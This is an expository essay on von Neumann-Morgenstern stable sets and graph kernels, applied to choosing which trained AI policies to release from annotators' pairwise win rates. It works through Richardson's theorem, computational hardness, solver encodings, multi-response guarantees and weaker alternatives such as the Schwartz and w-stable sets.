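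The procedure can always continue, because a finite pool without cycles always has an undominated candidate, by the same argument as in the earlier proof about reward functions. The result is unique because every step is forced. A stable set must include every candidate that nothing dominates and exclude every candidate that a member dominates. Candidates excluded this way cannot rule out others. If dominance is also transitive, one round is enough, and the stable set is the core.

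These forced steps can produce a strange result. In an example essentially the same as one from Brandt and colleagues, K dominates L, L dominates M, N and O, and every other pair is undecided. The unique stable set is {K, M, N, O}. It excludes only L, which has the highest number of wins minus losses, and includes all three policies that L beats. A weak policy can therefore be in a stable set just because every policy that dominates it is out.

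A more general version of the procedure also works with cycles. It starts from a semi-kernel, which is an internally stable group that dominates every outsider that dominates one of its members. In a pool without cycles, the undominated candidates form a semi-kernel. We delete the group and everything it dominates, find a stable set among the remaining candidates, and combine the two. The combination is stable for the whole pool. The group dominates none of the remaining candidates, because we deleted everything it dominates. None of them dominates a member of the group either, because the group would have dominated that candidate in return and we would have deleted it. Langlois and Meunier (2025), in *Revisiting Classical Results on Kernels in Digraphs*, credit this method to Hortensia Galeana-Sánchez and Victor Neumann-Lara.

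### Richardson's theorem

At a threshold of 0.6, A dominates B and E, B dominates C, C dominates D, and D dominates A. Every policy is now dominated by another, so the procedure for pools without cycles cannot start. In 1946 Moses Richardson proved that a finite pool with no odd cycle has a stable set. The only cycle here has four steps, so this pool has one. The proof, given here in a form close to Grinberg's, works by finding a semi-kernel.

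The first step is to divide the pool into strongly connected components. Two candidates belong to the same component if a chain of dominance leads from each to the other, and a candidate that is on no cycle forms a component by itself. Dominance between components cannot form a cycle, because the components in that cycle would then be a single component, so there is at least one component whose members are not dominated by any candidate outside it. In the example, this top component is {A, B, C, D}, and E is a component by itself.

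We pick any member r of the top component and label each member "even" or "odd" by the number of steps in a chain of dominance from r to that member, with r itself even. This works only if all chains from r to the same member x have the same parity. Suppose one had an even number of steps and another an odd number. Some chain leads from x back to r, and adding it to each gives two round trips, one of which has an odd number of steps.

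Every odd round trip contains an odd cycle. If the trip passes through some candidate twice, it splits there into two shorter round trips, one of which is odd, and we can keep splitting the odd one until no candidate repeats. Since the pool has no odd cycles, the labels are consistent. The splitting argument also holds in infinite pools, where *Parity-safe digraphs with countably many ends are kernel-perfect* (2026) uses it.

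Inside the component, a member can dominate only members with the opposite label. If the component has more than one member, every member is dominated by some member with the opposite label. Nothing outside dominates the component, so the even members form a semi-kernel, and so do the odd members. If the component has only one member, that member is undominated and is a semi-kernel by itself.

We then delete one of the halves and everything it dominates. The remaining pool is smaller and still has no odd cycle, so we can repeat this until no candidates are left, which proves the theorem. The argument requires a finite pool, because an infinite pool can lack an undominated candidate even without cycles, as *Characterizing Von Neumann-Morgenstern Stable Sets in Infinite Sets* (2026) points out.

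In the example, if we start from A, then B is one step away, C is two and D is three, so the halves are {A, C} and {B, D}. If we choose {A, C}, we delete B, D and E, and {A, C} is a stable set. If we choose {B, D}, we delete A and C, but E remains, because B and D each beat it with a win rate of only 0.55. We then add E, and the stable set is {B, D, E}.

E is the weakest policy in the pool, since it loses to all four others under bare majority. It belongs to the second set because A, the only policy that dominates it at this threshold, is not in that set.

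No other set is stable at 0.6. A stable set that contains A must exclude B, D and E, so it must include C, because only B dominates C. A stable set without A must include D, the only policy that dominates A, as well as B and E, which only A dominates. It must exclude C, because B dominates C.

Chen, Chen and Zang note in *A Polyhedral Description of Kernels* that Richardson's proof gives a polynomial-time algorithm, so the running time of the whole procedure grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the pool. The labels also provide a quick test for odd cycles. If every component is labelled by the same method, an odd cycle exists exactly when some policy dominates another with the same label in the same component.

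### Even cycles and multiple stable sets

Odd cycles can prevent a stable set from existing, and even cycles can allow more than one. Grinberg proves that a finite pool without even cycles has at most one stable set. Suppose K and L are two different stable sets, and take a candidate in K but not in L. Since L is stable, some member of L dominates this candidate, and that member can't be in K, because K is internally stable. By the same argument, some candidate in K but not in L dominates that member in turn. Because the pool is finite, we eventually return to an earlier candidate, and the cycle this completes is even because its members alternate between the two sets. In the example, {A, C} and {B, D, E} alternate along the four-step cycle.

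Here are the stable sets of the five policies at every threshold, where each row includes its lower limit but not its upper one:

| Threshold | Odd cycle | Stable sets |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 to 0.51 | yes | none |
| 0.51 to 0.52 | yes | {B, D} |
| 0.52 to 0.55 | no | {A, C} and {B, D} |
| 0.55 to 0.62 | no | {A, C} and {B, D, E} |
| 0.62 to 0.64 | no | {A, C} |
| 0.64 to 0.65 | no | {A, B, C} |
| 0.65 to 0.66 | no | {A, B, C, E} |
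| 0.66 and above | no | {A, B, C, D, E} |

A pool with no odd cycles always has a stable set, but the second row shows that a pool with an odd cycle can have one too. There, A dominates C, C dominates D, and D dominates A, yet {B, D} is stable because B, which is outside the cycle, dominates C.

Raising the threshold can only remove dominance, so it never creates an odd cycle. If a pool has no odd cycles at some threshold, it therefore has a stable set at that threshold and at every higher one. Chen and colleagues restate Richardson's theorem as saying that a relation has no odd cycle exactly when it has a stable set after any deletion of candidates and instances of dominance. So if a pool has both a stable set and an odd cycle, a small change to the pool can leave it without a stable set.

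The table also shows that changing the threshold can completely change the stable set. The only stable set is {B, D} at 0.51 and {A, C} at 0.62. A developer who picks the threshold after seeing the win rates can in effect choose which policies are selected.

### Chords of odd cycles

Some pools with odd cycles are still certain to have a stable set. The best-known conditions that guarantee one involve chords. A chord is an instance of dominance between two members of a cycle that is not one of the cycle's own steps. Langlois and Meunier state a 1984 theorem by Galeana-Sánchez and Neumann-Lara that a stable set exists if every odd cycle has at least two chords whose winners are next to each other on the cycle.

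For a concrete case, suppose ten annotators rank five policies, numbered 1 to 5. Three of them give the ranking 12345, three give 51234, two give 45123 and two give 23451. At a threshold of 2/3, there is a five-step cycle:

| Comparison | Win rate |
|---|---|
| 1 over 2 | 0.8 |
| 2 over 3 | 1.0 |
| 3 over 4 | 0.8 |
| 4 over 5 | 0.7 |
| 5 over 1 | 0.7 |

Policy 1 also beats 3, and 2 beats 4, both with a win rate of 0.8. The winners of these two chords, 1 and 2, are neighbours on the cycle. The other three pairs are undecided and there is no other odd cycle, so the theorem guarantees a stable set. In fact there are two, {1, 4} and {2, 5}. Without the chords there would be none, as with the five rotated rankings in the previous section. One chord would be enough, so the theorem's condition is sufficient but not necessary.

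For win rates with a threshold of at least one half, the theorem does not apply to any pool that contains a three-step cycle. Any two members of such a cycle are already neighbours, so a chord would have to reverse one of the cycle's steps. Two policies would then dominate each other, which is impossible at these thresholds. The theorem can be useful at a threshold of 2/3 or more, where three-step cycles cannot occur if each annotator has a transitive ranking. Another theorem, by Pierre Duchet, guarantees a stable set if every odd cycle has two steps on which the policies dominate each other. Because win rates do not allow such steps, Duchet's theorem adds nothing to Richardson's theorem here.

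Langlois and Meunier extend the 1984 theorem by offering two alternatives to its condition. If x dominates y along a chord, the cycle also contains a longer chain of dominance from x to y, which the chord bypasses. They call a chord odd if it bypasses an odd number of steps, and short if it bypasses exactly two. Two chords cross if their endpoints alternate around the cycle, and they are nested if, going around the cycle, both ends of one lie between the start and end of the other, which runs in the same direction. A stable set exists if every odd cycle meets at least one of these conditions:

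- It has two chords whose winners are neighbours on the cycle.
- It has two odd chords that are neither crossing nor nested.
- It has two crossing chords, one short and one odd.

Both new conditions need an odd chord. Replacing the steps it bypasses with the chord turns an odd cycle into a shorter odd cycle, so the shortest odd cycle in a pool of win rates has no odd chords and must still meet the original condition. In a five-step cycle, an odd chord would create a three-step cycle, which rules out all three conditions. The new conditions can therefore help only with cycles of seven or more steps.

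Langlois and Meunier also say that nobody knows whether a polynomial-time algorithm can check these conditions or find a stable set when they hold. The chord theorems are therefore more useful for understanding why a stable set exists than for finding one.

A more practical result applies when annotators compare policies on two criteria, such as accuracy and safety. Suppose we redefine dominance so that x dominates y if x is clearly better on at least one criterion, and "clearly better" is transitive within each criterion. A theorem by Sands, Sauer and Woodrow then guarantees a stable set, even if some policies dominate each other, and a polynomial-time algorithm can find one. Langlois and Meunier prove that a weaker requirement than transitivity is enough. The guarantee doesn't extend to three criteria. If A is clearly better than B only on the first, B than C only on the second, and C than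 A only on the third, the policies form a three-step cycle with no stable set.

### Why the general problem is hard

When a pool has odd cycles and no theorem applies, deciding whether a stable set exists can be very hard. Václav Chvátal proved in 1973 that the general problem is NP-complete. Anyone can quickly check whether a proposed set is stable, but unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can decide for every pool whether a stable set exists.

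The proof turns logic puzzles into dominance relations. A puzzle has variables that can be true or false, and a list of clauses such as "x or not-y or z", each of which needs at least one true part. Brandt and colleagues adapt Chvátal's construction to relations in which two candidates never dominate each other. Its main part works as follows:

1. For each variable, create four policies that form a four-step cycle. A stable set must contain one of the two opposite pairs, and we let one pair mean "true" and the other "false".
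2. For each clause, create three policies that form a three-step cycle.
3. For each variable x, let one policy from its "true" pair dominate all three policies of every clause that contains x. Let one policy from its "false" pair do the same for every clause that contains not-x.

A three-step cycle has no stable set of its own, so a stable set for the whole pool must include, for each clause, a policy from outside that clause's cycle that dominates all three of its members. This is possible for every clause at once exactly when the puzzle has a solution. A fast test for whether a stable set exists would therefore solve any such puzzle quickly.

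Brandt and colleagues then add another four-step cycle and let one of its policies dominate every clause policy. The pool now always has a stable set, but the policies next to the one that dominates the clause policies belong to a stable set only if the puzzle has a solution. So it can be hard to tell whether a particular policy belongs to any stable set, even when we know one exists. Majority preferences can produce all of these relations, because a theorem by McGarvey, which Brandt and colleagues cite, shows that any relation in which no two candidates dominate each other is the majority preference of some group of voters with strict rankings.

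When there are no odd cycles, Richardson's method quickly finds a stable set, but finding the smallest one is still hard. Chen and colleagues prove this with a construction in which some policies dominate each other. That can't happen with win rates, but the proof still works if we replace each such pair with a four-step cycle. A developer who wants to maintain as few models as possible may therefore face a harder problem than one who will accept any stable set.

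### Using a solver

None of this hardness matters much for small pools. Twelve policies have only 4,096 subsets, and a computer can check them all almost instantly. For tens or hundreds of policies, a developer can use a general-purpose solver. Chen and colleagues give a suitable encoding. Each policy i has a variable x(i), which is 1 if the policy is in the set and 0 if it is not, and the constraints are:

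- x(i) + x(j) ≤ 1 whenever i dominates j.
- x(j) + the sum of x(i) over all i that dominate j ≥ 1, for every policy j.

The first constraint is internal stability and the second is external stability, so the solutions are exactly the stable sets. If there is no solution, the pool has no stable set. The variables have to be whole numbers because, in a three-step cycle, setting every variable to ½ satisfies all the constraints even though no stable set exists.

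The same constraints can be written as a Boolean satisfiability (SAT) problem, the kind used in the hardness proof. *Finding kernels or solving SAT* (Walicki and Dyrkolbotn, 2012) studies the connection between SAT and finding a stable set. A pool of 200 policies gives 200 variables and at most 20,100 constraints, which is a small problem for a modern solver. The hardness result still means that some pools of this size could be too hard for any solver, but those pools need many interlocking cycles, and the evidence so far suggests that cycles between whole models are rare.

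A developer can shrink the problem before running the solver. Brandt and colleagues show that if every member of some group dominates every policy outside it, no outsider can belong to a stable set. If an outsider u belonged to one, no member of the group could be in the set, because that member would dominate u. But only another member of the group can dominate a member, so the set would fail external stability. In the five-policy example, A, B, C and D all dominate E at thresholds below 0.55, so the developer can drop E. At 0.55 this reduction stops working, and E enters a stable set for the first time.

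The pool may have other stable sets with quite different members, so one solution is rarely enough. To find them all, we can add a constraint that forbids the solution just found and rerun the solver, repeating until it finds no more. To test whether a policy belongs to any stable set, we can fix its variable at 1 in the original problem and check whether the solver finds a solution.

The direction of the arrows matters when using graph software. *On Computing Digraph Kernels* (Bisdorff, 2022) distinguishes kernels that can serve as first-choice recommendations from those that can serve as last-choice recommendations. In a last-choice kernel, every outsider dominates some member. Software that expects arrows in the opposite direction will return last-choice kernels without warning. At a threshold of 0.6, the only last-choice kernel of the five policies is {B, D, E}, which is also one of their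 two stable sets, and this is a good reason to be suspicious of that set.

### Uncertain win rates

A solver gives an exact answer for one dominance relation, but a small error in the win rates can change that answer. Gurvich and Naumova describe a pool of 43 candidates, each of which dominates three others in a regular pattern. The pool has no stable set, but removing any one of its 129 instances of dominance gives it one. Such a pool is unlikely to arise in practice, but it shows that one borderline pair can decide whether a stable set exists.

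The previous section recommended trusting a stable set only if it remains stable however the unresolved pairs turn out. Two small changes to the encoding find these sets directly. The first constraint now also covers every unresolved pair, so the two policies in such a pair cannot both be members. The second constraint now counts only confirmed dominance, so no outsider is excluded because of an uncertain comparison. The solutions are exactly the sets that remain stable in every case.

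Suppose the five-policy win rates come from 4,000 comparisons per pair. By the earlier sampling bound, each confidence interval extends about 0.027 to either side. At a threshold of 0.6, only the pair A and D is unresolved, because D beats A with a win rate of 0.62. No other policy could dominate A, so a set that is stable whether or not D dominates A must contain A. It must then exclude B, D and E, and include C to dominate D. {A, C} is therefore stable in both cases, while {B, D, E} is stable only if D dominates A. Resolving this pair as well would take 7,490 comparisons per pair by the same bound.

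## Acting on a set instead of a single best policy

### What membership guarantees

At a threshold of 0.51, the only stable set of the five policies was {B, D}. A developer who keeps these two can claim that, for each policy left out, annotators prefer B or D with a win rate of at least 0.55.

The members can still lose to policies outside the set. A beats B and C beats D, both by wider margins than the ones that keep A and C out. The developer therefore needs to keep both members, so that at least one of them beats any challenger.

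Karmokar and Mishra (2026), in *von Neumann-Morgenstern stable sets in job matching problems*, study firms that hire teams of workers and interpret a stable set as a menu of contracts. Dropping a contract from the menu removes the justification for excluding others. Likewise, a developer can't later retire D to save money and still call the remaining set stable, because nothing left in it justifies excluding A.

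The guarantee also covers only the policies in the pool. If a competitor releases a model that beats both B and D, the set is no longer stable, and the developer has to recompute it with the new model included.

### The objection from beaten members

It seems odd to keep B and drop A when annotators prefer A to B by almost two to one. Kuvalekar (2022) makes this objection in *Matching with Incomplete Preferences*, using a chain of three alternatives. The only stable set contains the top and bottom alternatives but not the middle one, much as {K, M, N, O} left out L in the earlier example.

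Kuvalekar proposes a rule against this, "Exclude the bottom", which forbids choosing an alternative that dominates nothing and is dominated by something. At a threshold of 0.6, the stable set {B, D, E} breaks this rule, because E dominates nothing and A dominates E. The other stable set, {A, C}, satisfies it. In the three-step chain, though, the only stable set breaks the rule, so anyone who accepts the rule must sometimes reject every stable set.

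The standard reply is that A is not a credible challenger to B, because A loses to D, which is in the set. This can deter von Neumann and Morgenstern's players from proposing A if they expect D to replace it, unless they would also be happy with D. Ray and Vohra (2015), in *The Farsighted Stable Set*, recount John Harsanyi's 1974 criticism that the stable set treats players as short-sighted. A far-sighted supporter of D could propose A because they expect D to replace it.

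Consider a user who receives only B's answer. She points out that most people prefer A's answers, and the developer replies that most people prefer D's answers to A's. But she isn't getting D's answer either, and switching to D would gain the average user almost nothing, because B and D are almost level. The reply also doesn't deter anyone, since users don't propose policies and wait to see what replaces them.

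The reply's reason against releasing A alone applies even more strongly to releasing B alone. A's worst win rate is 0.38, against D, while B's is 0.36, against A. A has the best worst-case win rate of the five policies and the best average, about 0.55. It therefore looks like the best choice for a developer who will give every user the same policy, yet the only stable set at this threshold excludes it. The reply works only if users have access to every policy in the set.

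A developer who concedes every objection can end up back at the start, replacing B with A, A with D, D with C and C with B. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) finds a similar problem in training. When preferences form a three-step cycle, a method that repeatedly retrains a model on fresh comparisons can oscillate instead of settling. The paper suggests anchoring the model more strongly to a fixed reference, or taking fewer of the compared responses from the current model. Committing to a stable set would also end the developer's switching, but so would committing to a single policy such as A.

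### Choosing between several stable sets

At a threshold of 0.6 the pool has two stable sets, {A, C} and {B, D, E}, and the definition doesn't favour either. Here is how they compare on some natural tie-breaks:

| | {A, C} | {B, D, E} |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest win rate of any member against any policy | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| Lowest win rate among the best replies to outsiders | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| Worst win rate of a member drawn at random, with equal chances | 0.49 | 0.44 |
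| Number of policies to maintain | 2 | 3 |

All four favour {A, C}, but they won't always agree, and each has a drawback. The first three use the size of the win rates, which the dominance relation leaves out. A developer who trusts those sizes enough to choose between stable sets could arguably use them for the whole decision, picking the policy, pair or random mixture with the best worst case without ever computing a stable set.

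Counting members has a different problem. Suppose the developer adds two near-copies of A that tie with A and with each other, and that have the same results as A against every other policy. Any stable set that contains A must also contain both copies, because no member dominates them. {A, C} then grows to four members and {B, D, E} becomes the smaller set, although the users' preferences haven't changed. This could easily happen by accident, since developers often have several checkpoints of the same model. A developer who wants to compare sets by size should merge near-copies first.

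Safety is a better reason to reject a set, because it brings in information that the comparisons may lack. But the developer should remove unsafe policies before computing the stable set, even when that gives a less convenient answer. Suppose that at 0.51 the developer finds that B gives dangerous advice. Deleting B from the stable set {B, D} leaves only D, which does not dominate C, so the guarantee that some member of the set dominates each policy outside it no longer holds. Deleting B from the pool first leaves A, C and D in a three-step cycle, all of them dominating E, so there is no stable set.

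Economists also add conditions to narrow down the stable sets. Karmokar and Mishra require that, for every matching of workers to firms in the set, the set also includes the outcome that gives the firms all the surplus. If no firm has exact ties between teams, a stable set of this kind exists only when one matching is efficient, and that set is unique. They consider the condition plausible where firms have a lot of bargaining power. Their uniqueness result therefore depends on an assumption about bargaining power, just as a developer's tie-break depends on a judgement about what users are owed.

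### Showing several responses

The most direct way to make the whole set available is to show one response from each member and let the user pick. Suppose each user ranks the responses and picks her favourite. Whenever she prefers D's response to A's, she also prefers her pick to A's. The pair {B, D} therefore has a win rate of at least 0.62 against A, and by the same argument at least 0.63 against C and 0.55 against E. External stability benefits each user directly here, because for any policy outside the set, the responses she sees include one from a member that beats it.

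This guarantee does not depend on internal stability. At a threshold of 0.51, {A, C} is not a stable set, because A beats C with a win rate of 0.52. But if users see both responses, {A, C} wins at least 64 per cent of comparisons with every policy outside the set, which is a better guarantee than {B, D} offers. Adding a response never makes the user's favourite worse, so the only reason to leave out a beaten policy is that another answer takes compute to produce and time to read.

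A Condorcet winning set, a concept from social choice theory, fits this use better than a stable set. It is a group of candidates such that no outsider has a majority of voters who prefer it to every member. Every stable set meets this condition, since each outsider loses to some member, but members of a Condorcet winning set may beat each other. *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (Cai and Zheng, 2026) builds on this concept and cites a proof that six candidates are always enough to form such a set. A stable set, however, may be large or may not exist.

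A developer can't calculate exactly how well a slate will do from pairwise win rates alone. Against A, the pair {B, D} could win from 62 to 98 per cent of comparisons, depending on how much the users who prefer B to A overlap with those who prefer D to A. The full rankings recommended earlier would give the exact figure.

### What several responses can achieve

Cai and Zheng work out the best guarantee that a given number of responses can provide. A policy produces k responses to a prompt, and a user drawn at random compares them with one response from a rival policy. The policy succeeds if the user likes at least one of its responses at least as much as the rival's, so an identical response counts as a success. They call the policy (k, f(k))-robust if it succeeds with probability at least f(k) for every prompt and every rival. "Asymptotic universal alignment" means that f(k) approaches one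 as k grows.

The best general guarantee with k responses is k/(k + 1), which is ½ for one response, ⅔ for two, ⅘ for four, and 9/10 for nine. For each k, some ordinary policy reaches this rate when the developer draws k independent responses from it, so the developer doesn't need a special model that writes several answers together.

The proof uses a symmetric game with k + 1 players. Each player chooses a policy, and their score is the probability that a user strictly prefers their response to all the others. This game has an equilibrium in which everyone uses the same policy. Each response is then equally likely to be the user's strict favourite, so each player's score is at most 1/(k + 1). No player can improve their score by switching policies, so no rival policy can beat all k responses from the equilibrium policy more than 1/(k + 1) of the time.

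No method can guarantee more. Suppose there are m possible responses and every ranking of them is equally common among users. With k draws, some response is missing with a probability of at least 1 − k/m. When it is missing, at least 1/(k + 1) of users prefer it to everything on offer. A rival that always gives this response therefore holds the policy's success rate to

k/(k + 1) × (1 + 1/m),

which approaches k/(k + 1) as the number of possible responses grows.

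The guarantee depends on the k responses being different enough. Suppose 55 per cent of users prefer response y₁ and 45 per cent prefer y₂. Nash learning from human feedback (Munos et al.) looks for the policy with the best worst-case win rate against a single response. Here that policy always answers y₁. Sampling it a hundred times only produces copies of y₁, so 45 per cent of users still prefer a rival that answers y₂. Training on a reward function has the same effect once the policy collapses to the top-scoring response.

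A policy that gives each response half the time does much better with two draws. It disappoints a user only if both draws are the response she doesn't want, which happens with probability ¼. Its success rate is about 0.89 against y₂ and 0.86 against y₁. Sampling evenly from all possible responses doesn't work in general, though, because when there are many and most are bad, the number of draws needed is roughly proportional to the number of responses.

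Offering diverse responses has a drawback if users don't read all of them. Cai and Zheng show that a policy that meets the optimal guarantee for k responses still guarantees ℓ/(k + 1) when it shows only ℓ of them. A policy built for four responses therefore guarantees only ⅕ to someone who reads one, whereas the Nash policy guarantees ½. Before training, the developer should know how many responses people will read.

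The rates are lower if the rival also shows several responses. Against any ℓ responses, the same equilibrium policy guarantees (k + 1 − ℓ)/(k + 1), and nobody knows whether this is the best possible for ℓ above one. Against ℓ independent draws from a single policy, the best guarantee is k/(k + ℓ), though reaching it may require a different policy. For k = 5 and ℓ = 2, these guarantees are about 0.67 and 0.71.

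For a developer who can train a new policy, this approach has three advantages over a stable set. A solution always exists, the developer chooses how many responses to show, and the guarantee covers rivals outside the pool. A stable set works with existing models, so it requires no new training. There is little evidence yet that either works in practice. Cai and Zheng report no experiments with language models, and they note that users may not want to read many responses and that an automatic selector may choose badly.

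### Who each member serves

Under a majority rule, the same close split can leave almost half the users without their preferred answer. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) use a similar near-tie in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* to argue for proportional alignment. They want the probability of each response to be at least a fixed fraction of the share of people who rank it first. They also want to limit what a group can gain by misreporting its preferences, so that no group smaller than the whole population can make its favourite certain. Neither standard reward training nor Nash learning satisfies these conditions.

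A stable set gives some protection to large minorities. Suppose each annotator has a ranking and a share w of them rank response y first. Then no rival can have a win rate above 1 − w against y. If w is at least 1 − t, where t is the threshold for dominance, nothing dominates y, so every stable set contains it. A threshold of 0.6 protects any response that 40 per cent of annotators rank first, and a threshold of ⅔ protects any response that a third rank first. Under bare majority, half of the annotators must rank a response first to guarantee its inclusion, and in the 55–45 example the only stable set is {y₁}.

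Smaller groups get no such promise, and a member of a stable set may be nobody's favourite. Consider two populations:

- Half the people rank three responses ABC and half rank them CBA.
- Half rank them BAC and half rank them CAB.

Every pair is tied in both populations, so the two have the same pairwise win rates and the same stable set, {A, B, C}. But B is nobody's first choice in the first population and the first choice of half the people in the second.

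For this reason, Kim and colleagues note, no method based only on pairwise data can carry out a random dictatorship, which draws a person at random and uses that person's favourite response. Random dictatorship would satisfy both of their conditions perfectly. Their method instead estimates which population shares are consistent with the win rates and uses that estimate to choose a policy. A setting controls the trade-off between proportionality and choosing a Condorcet winner. A developer who already has a stable set could get better information by asking annotators which member of the set they like best.

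### Giving each user one answer

Reading several responses is tiresome, and some products can show only one. The developer can then route each conversation to the member of the set that seems to suit the user. In the 55–45 example, a router that guesses preferences correctly 70 per cent of the time gives 70 per cent of users their favourite. Always answering y₁ gives 55 per cent their favourite, so a router that is right less often than that is worse than no router. External stability doesn't help with the guessing, because it guarantees that some member beats each outsider overall but doesn't identify which users prefer that member.

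*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* warns that personalised models may narrow the information people see and reinforce their existing views. Routing by user carries this risk, which routing by type of task mostly avoids. The survey mentions combining several outputs into a consensus statement as another option. This may be useful, but the statement is a new response that no annotator has compared with anything, so the stable set's guarantee doesn't cover it.

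Drawing a member of the stable set at random requires no knowledge of the user. In the five-policy pool, choosing A or C with equal chances has a worst-case win rate of 0.49, compared with 0.38 for always using A. But random choice does not perform this well for every stable set. The stable set {K, M, N, O} excludes L because K dominates it. If K beats L with a win rate of 0.7 and L beats each of the other three with 0.9, a random member wins only 25 per cent of comparisons with L. Showing all four responses would win at least 70 per cent.

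The weights in a random draw therefore need their own justification. In *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026) choose them to maximise the worst-case win rate. When they pooled all votes from LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena), this method put all the probability on one model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. When they divided the votes by prompt language and maximised the worst result across four groups, it spread the probability over Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Opus 4.

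Unless there were exact ties, the pooled result means that Gemini 2.5 Pro was a Condorcet winner, so it would have been the only member of the stable set under bare majority. The case for several models was based on differences between groups of users, which a stable set computed from pooled votes would not have reflected. A developer who cares about these differences should check the win rates within each group before deciding that one model is enough.

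Even a well-chosen draw gives a user only one answer, and she may prefer another. But over many conversations, random draws expose people to more variety. The survey suggests this could help in creative work, where aligned models tend to repeat a small range of responses.

### Using the set as a shortlist

A developer can also treat the stable set as a list of candidates for more expensive tests, such as expert review or a trial with real users. This relies less on the theory, since the tests make the final decision. But a shortlist should keep the policy that those tests would choose, and a stable set is not designed to do that. At 0.51, it drops A, the policy with the best average and the best worst case.

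A safer shortlist includes every policy that belongs to at least one stable set, plus any other policy that beats one of them. At 0.51 the shortlist contains A, B, C and D. At 0.6 it contains all five policies, because each belongs to one stable set or the other. This approach is cautious but not very selective, so a developer with a large pool may need a different criterion to get a manageable list.

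### The lack of direct applications

No published work appears to apply von Neumann–Morgenstern stable sets to trained policies, so using them to decide which models to release is a proposal without experiments. The closest theoretical work, *Characterizing Von Neumann-Morgenstern Stable Sets in Infinite Sets*, is motivated by cyclic preferences but studies abstract relations. The closest applied work, by Khalaf and colleagues, defines its sets differently, as the models that can receive positive probability in a best worst-case mixture.

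One reason may be that real pools of policies often have a clear best member. *Game Arena* (2026) compared eight language models by their results in games and drew an arrow from one model to another if the first had won more of their comparisons. The graph had no cycles, so one model was a Condorcet winner unless some models were tied.

Karmokar and Mishra quote an older explanation from the game theorist Robert Aumann, who wrote in 1985 that the theory of stable sets had not been more successful because it was "so difficult to work with". Each new class of games required its own difficult mathematics. This is a much smaller obstacle for a finite pool of models, where a solver can usually do the computation.

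A useful first experiment would show one group of users a response from each policy in a stable set, show a second group the same number of responses from the policies with the highest average win rates, and compare the two groups' satisfaction. In the five-policy pool at 0.51, the first group would see responses from B and D, and the second would see responses from A and C.

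## What to use when no stable set exists

A developer whose pool has no stable set can either change the dominance relation or accept a weaker kind of set. The simplest change is to raise the threshold, which can remove odd cycles but leaves more pairs undecided. Economists and graph theorists have proposed many weaker sets. All those compared below exist in every finite pool, but each gives up something that a stable set provides. Members may dominate one another, an outsider may not be dominated by any member, or the set may rule nothing out.

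Two pools from earlier sections are good test cases for the replacements. In the three-step cycle, A dominates B, B dominates C and C dominates A, each with a win rate of 2/3. This pool has no stable set. In the five-policy pool at a threshold of 0.6, A dominates B and E, B dominates C, C dominates D, and D dominates A. This pool has two stable sets, {A, C} and {B, D, E}, so we can see how far each replacement departs from them.

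Several of the replacements depend on the strongly connected components from the proof of Richardson's theorem, especially the top components, whose members no outsider dominates. The three-step cycle is a single top component. In the five-policy pool, the only top component is {A, B, C, D}, and at least one of its members dominates E.

### One policy from each top component

Adrian van Deemen proposed the generalised stable set in 1991. It keeps both conditions of a stable set but replaces dominance with indirect dominance, where x indirectly dominates y if a chain of dominance steps leads from x to y. Members of the same component indirectly dominate one another, so the set can include only one of them. Each member of a top component also indirectly dominates every lower policy that a chain from it can reach. A generalised stable set therefore consists of exactly one policy from each top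 component. The three-step cycle has three such sets, {A}, {B} and {C}, and the five-policy pool has four, {A}, {B}, {C} and {D}.

The weakness is that a chain gives little information about how its first and last policies compare. Suppose each case has a transitive ranking of the policies, and a win rate is the share of cases in which one policy ranks above another. If every step of a k-step chain has a win rate above t, each step fails in less than 1 − t of the cases. All k steps therefore hold, and the first policy ranks above the last, in more than 1 − k(1 − t) of them. At a threshold of 0.6, a two-step chain guarantees only a win rate above 0.2, and a three-step chain guarantees nothing.

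This can matter even in a pool without cycles. At a threshold of 0.62, the only stable set of the five policies is {A, C}, but the only generalised stable set is {A}. The generalised set leaves out D because a chain leads from A through B and C to D, even though 62 per cent of annotators prefer D to A.

*The solution of generalized stable sets and its refinement* (Han and van Deemen, 2021) points out another flaw: a generalised stable set may contain an alternative that everybody ranks below another. Suppose three annotators rank four policies as HJFG, GHJF and FGHJ. By majority, F beats G, G beats H, H beats J, and J beats F, so all four are in the top component and {J} is a generalised stable set, even though all three annotators prefer H to J.

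The extended stable set avoids the problem with cycle-free pools. *A Characterization Framework for Stable Sets and Their Variants* (Andrikopoulos and Sampanis, 2025) says that x beats y in the extended sense if some policy in x's component dominates some policy in y's component. In effect, the developer treats each component as one candidate, finds the unique stable set of components, and takes one policy from each component in it. Without cycles, every component has one member and the result is the ordinary stable set, which is {A, C} at 0.62. At 0.6, the extended stable sets are again {A}, {B}, {C} and {D}. The definition provides no way to choose among them, and {J} is still an extended stable set in the example with H and J.

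### Keeping the whole component

The Schwartz set avoids arbitrary choices by keeping every member of every top component. It is {A, B, C} in the three-step cycle and {A, B, C, D} in the five-policy pool. No outsider dominates any member, which stable sets do not guarantee. Andrikopoulos and Sampanis (2024), in *A Topological Characterization of the Existence of w-stable sets*, note that game theorists arrived at the same set under two other names. Its drawback, they add, is that it may include every alternative.

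*A reformulation of von Neumann–Morgenstern stability* (Peris and Subiza, 2013) proposes the m-stable set, which offers the same protection. No outsider may indirectly dominate a member, and if one member indirectly dominates another, the second must also indirectly dominate the first. These conditions hold exactly when the set consists of one or more whole top components, so the Schwartz set is the largest m-stable set, and in both test pools it is the only one.

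The two notions differ when there are several top components. At a threshold of 0.635, nothing dominates A or C in the five-policy pool, so {A}, {C} and {A, C} are all m-stable. A developer who picked {A} would leave out C even though nothing dominates it.

Han and Van Deemen (2016), in *On the solution of w-stable sets*, objected that an m-stable set may lack internal stability and fail to discriminate between policies in a cycle. In their w-stable set, no member indirectly dominates another, and each member indirectly dominates any outsider that indirectly dominates it. Such a set is non-empty and contains at most one policy from each top component. In both test pools, each w-stable set contains a single policy, as does each generalised stable set. The only w-stable sets that are not also generalised stable sets are those that omit a top component, and it is hard to see why a developer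 would want one.

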